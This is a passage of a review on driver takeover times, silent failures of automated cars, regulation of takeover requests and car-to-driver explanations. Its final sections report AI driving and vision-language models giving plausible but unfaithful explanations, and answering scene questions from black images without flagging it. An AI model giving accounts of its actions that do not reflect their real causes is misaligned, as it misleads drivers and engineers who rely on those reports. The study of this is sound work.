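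These figures are averages, and individuals vary much more. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, measured non-urgent takeovers by 26 people in a simulator at 70 mph, with and without a secondary task. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. A secondary task made their times longer on average and more variable.

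Zhang and colleagues also found, across studies, that conditions with a longer average takeover time nearly always had a wider spread of times (correlation 0.82). Something that slows the typical driver by a second will therefore probably slow the slowest drivers by more.

Even when the average response time looks safe, a dangerous number of people can be too slow. For example, Liang and colleagues cite an experiment in which older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average to respond, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has the long slow tail typical of human response times, about 8% of these drivers would take more than 7 seconds and 1.2% would take more than 10. If a fleet of cars issued 100,000 requests a day to people like this, about 1,200 responses would take more than 10 seconds.

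Most experiments are too small to reliably include the slowest drivers. Many of the studies that Zhang and colleagues collected had about 20 participants, and a group that size has only about a one in five chance of including anyone from the slowest 1 in 80. The extreme cases may also not fit the distribution, because a driver who has fallen asleep differs from one who is reading in more than response time. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues say that their results can't be used to decide what time budget is safe.

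However, some drivers respond slowly by choice. Nobody in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment was about to crash, so the person who took 25.7 seconds might have been much quicker in an emergency. Their review of earlier work, as summarised by Eriksson and colleagues, found that drivers took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it. But a driver who mistakes an urgent request for a routine one may still respond slowly.

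### Whether real takeovers would be faster or slower

Several features of the experiments, most clearly practice, make people look quicker than they would be on the road. People were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, and 92 of the 129 studies in the meta-analysis tested the same people under more than one condition. Gold and colleagues recorded only one takeover per person to avoid this problem, but even they had shown participants the takeover request during a familiarisation drive. The owner of a Level 3 car, by contrast, may go for weeks without a request.

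Participants also know they are in a driving experiment and that something will probably happen. Those who could anticipate a request to take over responded about half a second faster on average, though few studies have tested this. When someone never responds, researchers usually have no response time to record, so the average leaves out the worst results.

Other features may make people look slower. A crash in a simulator hurts nobody, so participants have less reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues compared the meta-analysis with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had reported from real cars, and calculated that these took 1.14 seconds on average. But the manufacturers were testing prototypes with trained drivers, whose job was to watch the road and who weren't reading or playing games. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how quickly an ordinary owner would respond.

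Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Zhang and colleagues think that simulators are more reliable for finding out what slows people down than for giving exact times. If so, the finding that people take longer with a phone in their hand probably holds on the road, but the figure of 1.33 seconds may not.

Many participants were young, with an average age of 28 in the BMW study and 26 in the one by Eriksson and colleagues. This may matter less than one would expect, because Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age in six studies that compared younger and older groups. Older people have slower simple reactions, but they may make up for this by being more cautious and taking over promptly even when they don't have to. The oldest groups had an average age of about 70, so the result is weak evidence about people over 80.

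Short sessions are harder to correct for. Drivers' attention can lapse within fifteen minutes, but a session that short can't reproduce the trust that builds up over months in a car that has never made a serious mistake.

### When the car gives no warning

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested how people cope with silent failures in three experiments on a Swedish test track with 106 Volvo Cars employees. The participants supervised a Volvo that drove almost perfectly for half an hour, following another car at up to 70 km/h on a rural road with no other traffic. Then the car in front swerved around an obstacle in the lane, either a stationary balloon car or a full rubbish bag.

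Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, later analysed the video from two of the experiments frame by frame. The obstacle first came into view about 11 seconds before the Volvo would reach it. The car in front then hid it until the Volvo was about 3 seconds and 60 m away. By the formula in the theory section, a driver then had a little over 1.5 seconds to start braking hard. Drivers could also steer around the obstacle, as nearly all of those who avoided it did.

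In the first experiment, the researchers told 30 drivers that the car could drive itself for the whole route but that they should supervise it. Nothing reminded them to pay attention. Eleven of them looked away from the road ahead, or closed their eyes, for more than 8 seconds at a time, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The Volvo braked by itself 2 seconds before it would have hit the balloon car, and only one driver had started to steer by then. Because the car braked, nobody knows how many of the others would have reacted in time.

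In the second experiment, 16 new drivers read a short manual that described the system's limits and their responsibility for safety. They got a warning message if they looked away for too long. After 15 minutes, the car drifted into the next lane, and six drivers let it. Fifteen minutes later, it headed for the rubbish bag without braking, and five drivers hit it even though they had already seen the car make a mistake.

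Drivers in the third experiment got much more help. Nearly all of the 60 participants attended a half-hour class, and the rest had the same training at the track. The instructors explained that the car didn't detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer around them. Half the drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel, and got a reminder if they let go. The car again did not respond to the obstacle.

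| Experiment | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second | Eyes on the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Third | Eyes on the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Eyes on the road | Balloon car | 3 of 15 |
| Third | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Third | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Balloon car | 5 of 15 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. The groups are too small to show which conditions were safest, but keeping hands on the wheel clearly did not eliminate crashes. Nine of the 30 drivers required to keep their hands on the wheel crashed, and seven of those nine were holding it 15 seconds before the collision. The drivers who crashed were also looking towards the obstacle as they approached it.

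After the experiment, participants rated how much they had trusted the car to handle the obstacle. Pipkorn and colleagues compared the 46 drivers with high trust and the 26 with low trust. On video, both groups first looked surprised at about the same time, roughly 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But the median driver with low trust started steering 1.9 seconds before reaching it, and the median driver with high trust only 1.1 seconds before. All 21 drivers who crashed had high trust. About half of them never steered, and none braked.

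So most of these drivers probably noticed that something unusual was happening but wrongly predicted what the car would do. One of them recalled thinking at first that the car might handle it. In the third experiment, 11 of the 16 drivers who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. They faced the dilemma described in the theory section, whether to intervene or wait for the car to brake. Drivers with high trust waited about 0.8 seconds longer than the others, and many of them responded too late.

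Some of the drivers may have looked at the obstacle without registering it. The researchers recorded whether people were looking at the road ahead, which doesn't prove that they had noticed what was there. Six of the drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they hadn't noticed the obstacle until the car in front moved away, although their eyes had been on it earlier. Victor and colleagues think a wrong prediction is the better explanation, but accept that further experiments need to test it. The trust ratings are also uncertain evidence, because drivers who have just hit a balloon car may say they trusted the system to explain why they crashed.

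Another objection is that the participants had little to fear. They were on a closed track with test staff in the car, and the obstacles were soft. Two of the five people who hit the bag in the second experiment said they had decided not to intervene, and some comments mentioned that a collision in a controlled test probably wouldn't be dangerous. Drivers on a public road might well be more careful, so 28% isn't an estimate of how many would crash there. But those drivers may also have come to trust the car over months of it driving faultlessly, and few of them will have had a class on its limits a week or so earlier.

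Other experiments also suggest that supervisors respond later because they expect the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues describe a study by Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues of adaptive cruise control, which normally keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead. When it failed without warning, its users braked later than people with ordinary cruise control, who knew they would have to brake themselves. A simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* (2026), found that drivers supervising a Level 2 system responded later to hazards, and with less time left before a collision, than people driving manually.

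Holding the wheel may be more useful when the car makes a steering mistake. Pipkorn and colleagues cite an experiment by Llaneras and colleagues in which the car drifted out of its lane. More drivers intervened successfully if the system made them hold the wheel after they had ignored reminders to look at the road. Pipkorn and colleagues also point out that a driver already holding the wheel may resist a sudden wrong movement by reflex. That reflex doesn't help when the car drives straight towards something.

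### The ten seconds in law

UN Regulation 157 covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. After the car issues a transition demand, the regulation's term for a takeover request, it must keep driving. If the person doesn't respond, the car must slow down and stop, but it may not start slowing until at least ten seconds after the demand. If there is a severe fault, it may start slowing immediately.

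Ten seconds is nearly four times the average in the meta-analysis and longer than either time budget in the BMW study. Even so, in the example of the older drivers who had been reading, about 1 in 80 would need longer, and the slowest person in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took more than 20 seconds.

However, if the driver hasn't responded after ten seconds, the car begins to brake. A driver who responds after 12 seconds can still take over, and if the driver never responds, the car comes to a stop. Stopping on a motorway is dangerous, but much less so than driving on with nobody in control. The regulation relies on the car rather than the driver when people are slow to respond, which seems the right choice given how little we can learn from the experiments about the slowest people.

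This works only if the car can identify the problem well in advance. At 130 km/h, the highest speed the regulation allows, a car travels about 360 m in ten seconds. If it then brakes at 4 m/s², the normal limit for this manoeuvre, it needs about another 160 m to stop, so it would have to issue the demand about 520 m before the problem. At that distance, a map can show the end of a motorway, but the car's sensors are unlikely to recognise a broken-down lorry. The regulation therefore requires the car itself to respond to an imminent collision by braking or swerving.

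The regulation also says that holding the wheel during a transition demand ends the automation only if the system confirms that the driver is attentive, which it can judge from the direction of their eyes or head. Many of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish track would have passed that test, but they didn't know they had to act, which they would have learned from a transition demand. A Level 3 driver is probably more at risk of the mistake seen in the BMW study, where people knew they had to act but changed lanes without looking over their shoulder.

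Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transition period to be long enough for the person to prepare to take control and then do so, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. This permits longer periods where people need them, but regulators will still have to decide how slow a driver to allow for.

The ten seconds don't apply to silent failures or to Level 2. UN Regulation 171, which has covered Level 2 systems since 2024, requires the car to monitor drivers' attention and warn them when it lapses. The reminders on the Swedish track worked well at keeping drivers' eyes on the road. About a third of the drivers in the first experiment looked away for more than 8 seconds at a time, while nobody in the second did, but almost a third of the drivers in the second still hit the bag.

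## Experiments in which the car explains itself

Most of the drivers who crashed on the Swedish test track had looked at the obstacle but expected the car to deal with it. They might have steered sooner if they had known the car wouldn't respond. A car can't warn the driver about an obstacle it has failed to detect, but it can show the objects it has detected and its planned path. The driver may then notice that the obstacle is missing.

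Researchers have tested displays like this one, along with spoken and written explanations, on drivers and passengers. They have usually asked people how the explanations made them feel, and less often measured whether people acted sooner.

### What researchers vary and what they measure

The simplest explanations describe what the car is doing ("Braking") or why ("Obstacle ahead"). A display can also outline the objects the car has detected, draw its planned path or show how uncertain the system is. Messages vary in detail, and some may name a van rather than just a vehicle. An explanation can come before, during or after the car's action. It can be spoken, written on a screen or shown on a head-up display, which projects images into the driver's view of the road.

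Researchers also measure different outcomes, and an explanation that improves one may do nothing for the others.

| Outcome | Usual measure | Why an improvement may not make anyone safer |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Ratings of how reliable the car seems | A driver who trusts the car too much waits too long |
| Comfort | Ratings of anxiety, annoyance or feeling safe | A relaxed driver may be watching less closely |
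| Understanding | Ratings of one's own awareness, or a test of it | People may understand too late, or only think they understand |
| Response | When and how people brake or steer | A fast response can still be the wrong one |

Comfort matters in its own right to a passenger in a driverless taxi, who cannot steer, but for a supervising driver it matters much less than a timely response.

### Messages before the car acts

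In an often-cited experiment, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014), in *Why did my car just do that?*, asked 64 students to drive 12 km in a simulator. The students steered and braked by hand, but the car braked automatically when a hazard such as debris or a jaywalking pedestrian suddenly appeared. One group heard what the researchers called a "how" message, "Car is braking"; a second heard a "why" message, "Obstacle ahead"; a third heard "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead"; and a fourth heard nothing. The researchers designed the messages as advance information, though the voice and the braking were only about a second apart.

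The researchers recorded six measures of driving, including collisions, speeding and missed stop signs. The groups differed clearly on only one, how often drivers strayed over the edge of the road. Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" did so 2.8 times on average, compared with 1.1 times for those who heard the full sentence. Hearing only "Obstacle ahead" made no difference compared with silence.

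The full sentence went with the safest driving, but it also left drivers feeling the most anxious and annoyed. Koo and colleagues suggest that it contained too much to process at once, and that "Car is braking" made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they steered less carefully. Both ideas are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them directly.

The result for straying may be a coincidence. If the six measures are independent, the chance that at least one would show a difference this clear by luck is about 6%. Straying over the edge during a half-hour drive is also different from responding to an emergency. And the car was right every time it braked, so nobody had to catch a mistake.

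Koo's dissertation, *Design requirements for car-to-driver interaction in the context of semi-autonomous driving*, covers four experiments, two of which used a real car with a visual display on public roads. Advance alerts made drivers less anxious and more alert. But drivers couldn't process several messages at once, and too much information overwhelmed them.

*Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested a car that explained its actions before taking them, one that explained them afterward, one that gave no explanation, and one that explained its plan and then let the driver approve or reject it. People trusted and preferred the car more when it explained itself before acting, but their anxiety and mental workload didn't differ. The researchers had expected more information to improve all four outcomes, according to the University of Michigan's *How can autonomous cars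 best communicate with drivers*. Robert, one of the researchers, concluded that explanations build trust only if they come before the car acts.

Asking the driver to approve every plan could work for an ordinary lane change, which can wait for an answer. It would not help if the car failed to detect a broken-down lorry, because there would be no braking plan for the driver to approve or reject.

### Explaining a takeover request

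When a car issues a takeover request, it could also give a reason. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) tested this at DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence. Twenty-three people aged 21 to 29 played a number puzzle on a tablet while a simulated car drove towards roadworks. Fifteen seconds before the roadworks, a beep signalled that they should take over. On some drives they also heard an explanation, a spoken notice 30 seconds before the roadworks, or both. Each person tried all four versions.

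| Version | Average rank (1 is best) | Time pressure (20-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Beep only | 3.6 | 6.6 |
| Beep, then explanation | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Advance notice, then beep | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Advance notice and explanation, then beep | 1.7 | 5.4 |

People preferred to get advance notice. Sixteen of the 23 ranked the beep alone last, and nobody ranked it first. Adding an explanation to the notice made no clear difference to the ranking. The explanation may have brought back much of the time pressure that the notice had reduced, although the researchers tested the four time-pressure scores only as a group. Trust and the other parts of workload didn't differ clearly.

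The explanations were probably too long. One described an erratic red car, how often it had changed lanes and the possibility that its driver was ill or drunk, and then told the participant to take over before the roadworks. At 150 words a minute, its 35 words take 14 seconds to say, nearly all the time between the beep and the roadworks. One participant understood from the beep that it was time to take over, but then forgot because the explanation distracted them. Even when the explanation came with the advance notice, eight people complained about its length or the amount of information.

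Wiehr and colleagues reported preferences, trust and workload but not takeover times, so their results can't show whether anyone took over better. They cite two earlier findings that are more encouraging. An early sound made people look at the road more and leave their other task sooner. An early explanation of the right manoeuvre led to faster responses and left more time before a collision.

A car can give thirty seconds' notice of only some problems. It can find roadworks on an up-to-date map, but the researchers acknowledge that it can't realistically predict half a minute ahead that somebody nearby will run a red light.

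An explanation given after the takeover doesn't compete with driving for the person's attention. Another simulator experiment gave such explanations to 20 of its 40 participants, each of whom experienced three takeovers. People who got the explanations felt they understood the system and the takeovers better, but they didn't trust or accept the car more. Their trust fell after a takeover caused by roadworks, while the control group's trust stayed the same. This drop may be a good result, because they had just learned about something the car couldn't handle.

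People can feel well informed without being more aware of the situation. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) compared eight ways of presenting information with presenting none, in an online experiment with 225 people. Ratings were higher with the information, but abstract information didn't improve objectively measured situation awareness.

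The channel people prefer may not be the safest either. Participants in that experiment preferred purely visual information, but in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues, drivers responded 1.4 seconds faster to takeover requests with sound than to visual ones. The channel may matter little for trust. Avgousti's *Do you trust your autonomous vehicle?* tested spoken and written explanations on 36 people in virtual reality and found no significant difference in trust.

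*The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests* did find that more informative requests improved the takeover itself. Its 45 participants watched videos of a Level 3 drive and performed better when the cue was specific to the task than when it was generic. The advantage shrank when they had to make a lane decision between the cue and the takeover, though this interruption mattered less with practice. Real traffic may cause similar interruptions, so the benefit could be smaller on the road than in a quiet laboratory.

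### Explanations that reveal mistakes

If a car has misidentified something, an honest and detailed explanation will reveal the error. *A Transparency Paradox?* (Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2024) studied how passengers react when this happens. In the study, 39 people each took three virtual reality rides of about four minutes. The car always drove correctly, while a voice described its surroundings and explained its actions.

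On one ride, the descriptions were too vague to reveal errors. For example, vans, motorbikes and bicycles were all called "vehicles". On the other two rides the descriptions were specific, and 1 of 22 was wrong on one ride and 12 of 24 on the other. The voice might call a pedestrian a cyclist, or describe a green traffic light as switched off. Passengers could press a button whenever they felt confused, anxious or unsafe.

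| Explanations | Felt safe (1–7) | Felt anxious (1–7) | Wanted to take over (1–7) | Button presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 4.9 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Specific, 1 of 22 wrong | 4.9 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Specific, 12 of 24 wrong | 3.9 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.9 |

With many errors, people felt more anxious and pressed the button more often. One passenger wanted to look at the buildings but felt obliged to keep checking that the car was making the right decisions. With a single error, people felt about as safe and calm as with the vague descriptions, which suggests that detail itself wasn't the problem.

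Omeiza and colleagues call this a paradox because revealing errors can help developers and remote operators but may only worry a passenger who can't do anything about them. Some worry could be useful to a supervising driver if it led to closer monitoring. However, none of the errors affected how the car drove, so any takeover would have been unnecessary. The researchers didn't allow passengers to take over, so we don't know how many would have.

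People may overlook many wrong explanations. On the worst ride, passengers would have marked fewer than half of the twelve errors on average, even if each button press had marked a different one. But the researchers didn't ask them to report errors, so some passengers may have noticed a mistake without pressing the button.

In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025) tested wrong explanations with 232 people, who watched short videos of a simulated car. Each person saw nine situations three times each, with identical driving but a different explanation each time. For example, the car might brake for a pedestrian and, in one version, correctly explain this. In another, it gave the right action but the wrong reason, such as braking for a cyclist. In the third, it got both wrong, announcing that it was merging right because of a cyclist.

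| Explanation | Satisfaction with explanation (0–10) | Comfort relying on the car (0–10) | Chose to rely on the car | Confidence in its driving (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6.4 | 4.6 | 37% | 5.2 |
| Wrong reason | 3.1 | 3.5 | 24% | 3.7 |
| Wrong action and reason | 2.2 | 2.7 | 16% | 2.8 |

Wrong explanations made people less confident in the driving, even though the driving hadn't changed. When the car announced the wrong action, confidence fell by a further 0.45 points if carrying out that action would have caused a crash. Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that wrong explanations affected ratings of the driving, but the viewers' reaction was partly reasonable. A car that describes a pedestrian as a cyclist may have misidentified the person, and the same error could matter more next time.

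The inference is sound only if the explanation reflects what the driving software detected, and the viewers had no way to tell whether it did. If a separate program produces the explanations, they can be wrong even when the car drives well, or convincing even when it drives badly.

The size of the effect on the road is uncertain. Participants were 24 years old on average and could not control the car they were watching. They also saw the same drive several times, which made the wrong explanations easy to spot. A driver hears only one explanation of each event and must compare it with a scene that is already changing.

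### Displays for catching silent failures

In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested whether displays help drivers catch silent failures. In a moving simulator, 48 drivers supervised a Level 2 car through a town. A quarter had an ordinary view of the road. The others had a head-up display that drew coloured boxes around detected objects, a green line along the car's planned path, or both. The line covered the next three to five seconds, and its shading showed the car's margin for braking and steering.

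Each driver experienced six failures. In one, a pedestrian came out from behind a parked vehicle, and in another, a parked car suddenly pulled out. Depending on the display, the driver could see that a box was missing, that the green line ran into the hazard, or both. The car gave no alarm or takeover request. Drivers had around ten seconds from the first visible sign of the hazard to the collision.

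The table shows how each display compared with the ordinary view.

| Display | Self-rated situation awareness | Trust | Whether drivers intervened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.6 points higher | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Planned path | No clear difference | 16 points higher | No clear difference |
| Both | No clear difference | 21 points higher | No clear difference |

Average awareness was 5.2 out of 7, and trust scores ranged from 0 to 91. In a separate analysis, the planned path and the combined display each produced smaller gains in awareness.

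Drivers intervened before the collision in 186 of the 218 cases that the researchers analysed, with an average of about 1.1 seconds left. A car travelling at 50 km/h that brakes at 7 m/s² must start braking about 1 second before it would reach a stationary obstacle, so at that speed many interventions would be barely in time. The simulator paused as soon as a driver braked or turned the wheel far enough, and skipped the rest of the event. The researchers therefore counted an intervention as successful without testing whether it would have prevented the crash.

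Road conditions had a much clearer effect than the displays. Drivers intervened 0.6 seconds later at night than by day, and 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden at first.

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, because they raised drivers' awareness and drivers with higher awareness caught more failures. But drivers rated their awareness after each event, so the data could also be explained by drivers giving themselves higher ratings because they had just caught a failure. The researchers acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence these ratings.

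Drivers therefore rated their awareness higher, but there is no clear evidence that they responded better. The experiment was too small to rule out a useful benefit, because only 12 drivers used each display, which gave the researchers a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The researchers also cite earlier work in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved responses to silent failures, although in simpler situations.

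The rise in trust is a reason for caution, because every driver who crashed on the Swedish track had trusted the car highly. A display that raises trust without improving responses could make drivers wait longer to respond, even if it also contains the information they need.

Drivers in the experiment also had unusually good reason to look for clues, because they had practised with one failure and then met six more in a single drive. A car's owner might see thousands of correctly placed boxes before one is dangerously missing.

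Missing boxes will also sometimes be false alarms. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car passes 100,000 objects that matter for its driving and fails to detect 10 of them. The display shows no boxes for those 10, but a drawing fault also makes it omit the boxes for 1% of the objects the car has detected. The driver would see about 1,010 missing boxes, of which only about 1 in 100 would indicate a real failure. Drivers might learn to ignore missing boxes, as they might with other warnings that are usually false.

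An uncertainty display shows drivers how unsure the system is, so they don't have to notice that something is missing. Omeiza and colleagues describe two experiments by Kunze and colleagues. In one, an animated heartbeat showed the system's uncertainty, which increased situation awareness and helped people match their trust to what the system could do. In the other, the signal appeared at the edge of the driver's vision. This reduced workload and improved takeovers, so the experiment is evidence about how drivers respond as well as how they feel.

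Uncertainty displays can help only if the system is uncertain when it is about to fail. Fog may make the system less certain well before it loses track of the vehicle ahead. But if the software is highly confident that the road is clear when it isn't, the heartbeat display will not warn the driver.

### When the car should speak

A car that announced every event would probably annoy its passengers. *When2Talk* (Hamid, Li and Liang, 2026) tested a more selective voice with 41 passengers in virtual reality. On some rides, the voice described all six events immediately. On others, it described an emergency vehicle immediately, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and said nothing about a pedestrian crossing, a work zone or a mild slowdown.

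Passengers found the selective voice much less disruptive, rating the interruption at 2.1 instead of 3.7 on a seven-point scale. They also thought its timing more appropriate. Trust was almost identical, at about 5. However, they found the selective voice less useful, averaging 3.7 instead of 4.5. The difference came from the events it didn't mention, such as the pedestrian crossing, for which usefulness fell from 4.7 to 2.4.

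Some passengers wanted to hear about a pedestrian they could already see, to confirm that the car had detected the person too. If a car normally announces every pedestrian it detects, a passenger or driver can infer from silence that it has missed one. If it leaves out pedestrians who seem too obvious to mention, silence could mean either that it has detected the pedestrian or that it hasn't.

A supervising driver would need that confirmation more than a passenger would, because the driver has to decide whether to brake. A subtle symbol on a head-up display might provide it and disrupt the driver less than a voice. Hamid and colleagues didn't test this or measure any passenger response that could have prevented harm.

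People who already trusted automated cars were much more favourable to the selective voice (correlation 0.79 for how appropriate it seemed). If drivers could choose how much their cars explained, those most likely to wait too long might choose the least information.

### Whether explanations help people act in time

In principle, information from the car could give a driver several more seconds to respond. Suppose a car is travelling at 29 m/s and a broken-down lorry is visible from 200 m away. The display normally outlines vehicles at that distance, but this time no outline appears. A driver who notices this immediately has 4.8 seconds before hard braking must begin. That is three times as long as the driver would have after waiting to see whether the car brakes, because at its usual 4 m/s² it would start braking 105 m from the lorry, when only about 1.6 seconds are left.

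When the lorry comes into view at only 120 m, the driver gains at most about half a second. There would be no gain if the driver took half a second longer to spot a missing outline than to notice that the car isn't slowing down. Checking a dashboard screen could make things worse, since the car covers 29 m during a one-second glance away from the road.

Spoken explanations are also too slow for many emergencies. At 150 words a minute, "Obstacle ahead" takes about a second and "Car is braking due to obstacle ahead" takes nearly three. In the 120 m example, the driver has 2.1 seconds before braking must start, so the longer message would end too late. Drivers can act before the message ends, but the opening words "Car is braking" could persuade them that they don't need to.

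In an emergency, a short sound can help a lot by making a distracted driver look up. The driver will often see the reason on the road faster than a sentence could explain it. If not, a word or symbol that indicates the right action is probably more useful than an explanation of what went wrong. This fits the benefit from specific takeover cues and the earlier finding that explaining a manoeuvre in advance sped up responses.

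Advance information makes most sense when the car can predict the difficulty and the driver has time to use it. Roadworks, the end of a motorway and thickening fog are good candidates. A message about fog could prompt the driver to watch more closely before the car makes a mistake, even if the car can't detect the mistake. But the DFKI experiment suggests that such messages should be short.

Explanations might also help people learn between drives, when there is no hurry. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (Kaufman, 2025) describes a simulator study in which an AI coach explained how to drive a racing car. The right kinds of explanation improved how people later drove, as well as their confidence and trust. However, people supervising a self-driving car may wait months for a mistake, so they don't get the repeated practice involved in learning a racing technique.

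In the Swedish experiments, drivers trained on the car's limits crashed about as often as drivers who had only read a short manual. Some of the trained drivers may have trusted the car because it had driven faultlessly for half an hour, despite what they had learned about its limits.

An explanation straight after a failure might be more convincing, because the driver has just seen the limit. The fall in trust after the explained roadworks takeover is consistent with this, but the researchers measured how people felt, not how they handled a later silent failure. Experiencing a failure isn't always enough either. Some of the Swedish drivers had already seen the car make a mistake and still hit the rubbish bag.

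## Technical tests of machine explanations and failure warnings

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers wrote the car's explanations and knew which were right. A real car has to generate its own, and its driver can't see whether they match what the software is doing. Engineers can test this without drivers by changing the software's inputs and observing its outputs. They can also test how well a system predicts its own failures.

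### Four ways to explain a mistake

Suppose a self-driving car fails to slow down for a broken-down lorry. An attention map, or saliency map, colours the parts of the camera image that most influenced the software. If the lorry isn't coloured, the software probably gave it little weight.

A modular system gives more specific evidence because separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a path, and each passes on its results in a form that engineers can read. If the lorry isn't in the list of objects, the detection program missed it. If the list shows the lorry moving at 80 km/h, the estimate of its speed was wrong. If the lorry's entry in the list and its predicted movement are both correct, the fault is probably in the planning.

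A counterfactual describes a change to the scene that would have changed what the car did. Engineers can test one by editing a recording and running the software on it again. If the software brakes for a lorry edited to look dark but not for the same lorry in white, it may have failed to distinguish the white lorry from the sky.

A language model can also generate a sentence to explain the car's behavior, such as "Keeping speed because the lane ahead is clear". The sentence is easy to understand, but it may have little to do with why the car kept its speed.

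Many newer systems use a single end-to-end network that turns camera images directly into a path. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes the industry as increasingly adopting this design, partly because engineers can train the whole system together. But they can no longer check the results of separate programs. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) pointed out that such a network has no labelled internal states, only large sets of numbers. Engineers can also train it to draw boxes around objects, but they then have to show that the path depends on those boxes.

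Attention maps are also harder to interpret in an end-to-end network than in a modular system, where a map for the traffic-light program shows which pixels led it to report a red light. In an end-to-end network, a highlighted traffic light may have affected the speed, the steering or neither. Kim and colleagues cite earlier work in which removing regions that had no real effect on the output cut the strongly highlighted area by about 60%.

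### Plausible and faithful explanations

A faithful explanation reports what caused the system's behaviour. For example, a car might stop behind a van at a red light and display "Stopping for red light". That explanation is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the software responded only to the van, and the car may then drive through the next red light when there is no van in front.

*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) distinguishes behavioural from mechanistic faithfulness. Researchers can assess behavioural faithfulness from a system's outputs alone, for example by checking whether the stated reason fits the action. Mechanistic faithfulness requires the stated reason to be part of the process that produced the action, and researchers have to intervene in that process to establish it.

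Researchers can test whether a self-driving car's stated reason affects its planned path by editing the reason and leaving the camera images unchanged. If the path depends on the reason, changing "stop for the pedestrian" to "the road is clear" should change the path. Researchers can also remove the pedestrian from the images, which should change both the reason and the path if the pedestrian mattered.

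### The first explanations in sentences

Kim and colleagues made an early attempt to connect sentences to a driving network. They asked people to watch 6,984 dashcam videos, imagine they were driving instructors, and write down what the driver did and why. One network learned to predict the car's acceleration and changes of direction from the videos. Another learned to write descriptions and explanations, such as "The car slows down because it is approaching an intersection and the light is red".

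In one version, the researchers trained the explanation network to attend to roughly the same parts of the image as the driving network. In another, the explanation network used the driving network's exact attention map. For comparison, a third version could attend to any part of the image, so it could give a plausible reason unrelated to what had influenced the driving network.

Three people judged explanations of 250 video clips. They rated 66.0% of the explanations as correct with roughly matched attention, 62.4% with identical attention and 64.0% with unrestricted attention. The differences amount to a few clips and could easily be due to chance.

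The judges could assess whether an explanation fitted the video, but not whether it gave the driving network's actual reason for its behaviour. If the network had ignored a red light, the judges might have marked an accurate explanation as wrong. The training data had a similar weakness, because the people who wrote the reasons were guessing why somebody else had driven that way.

When the researchers pushed the driving network to concentrate on fewer regions, its attention maps became easier to read and the explanations improved, but its average error in predicting acceleration rose from 2.29 to 2.68 m/s².

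### Answering questions about a black image

Vision-language models generate text from images and text, so they can describe a road scene without special training. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether their answers depend on the images. It introduces DriveBench, a test with 20,498 pairs of questions and answers about driving scenes. The researchers gave 12 models clear images, images with 15 kinds of damage such as fog or a failed camera, and completely black images.

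The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice questions about what another road user was doing. Each question had three options, so random guessing would score about 33%. People scored 93% with clear images.

| Model | Clear images | Black images |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, smaller version | 59.0% | 56.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% |
| Qwen2-VL, larger version | 60.0% | 23.5% |

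GPT-4o did just as well without the images. The questions named the camera and gave the object's position in the image, and Xie and colleagues think models used these clues to guess. LLaVA-NeXT and the larger Qwen2-VL did much worse without the images, so they had been using them.

Models rarely gave an unprompted warning that their visual input was degraded. When a question mentioned the degradation, for instance by referring to a snowy day, most models became less accurate, partly because they sometimes gave "can't tell" as the answer. That answer would often be right in a real car, but a driver in fog needs the warning without asking.

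These models are now old, and newer ones may use images better. The test also can't show whether an explanation caused an action, because the models only answered questions and didn't drive. It does show that a convincing answer about a road scene is weak evidence that the model used the image.

### When the words and the path agree

Vision-language-action models generate a path as well as text. *Alpamayo-R1* presents one that first generates a short reason and then a path for the next six seconds. NVIDIA trained it on 700,000 video segments paired with reasons. People wrote or checked roughly a tenth of the reasons, and other AI models generated the rest. Like the dashcam explanations, these reasons are an observer's explanation of what a driver did.

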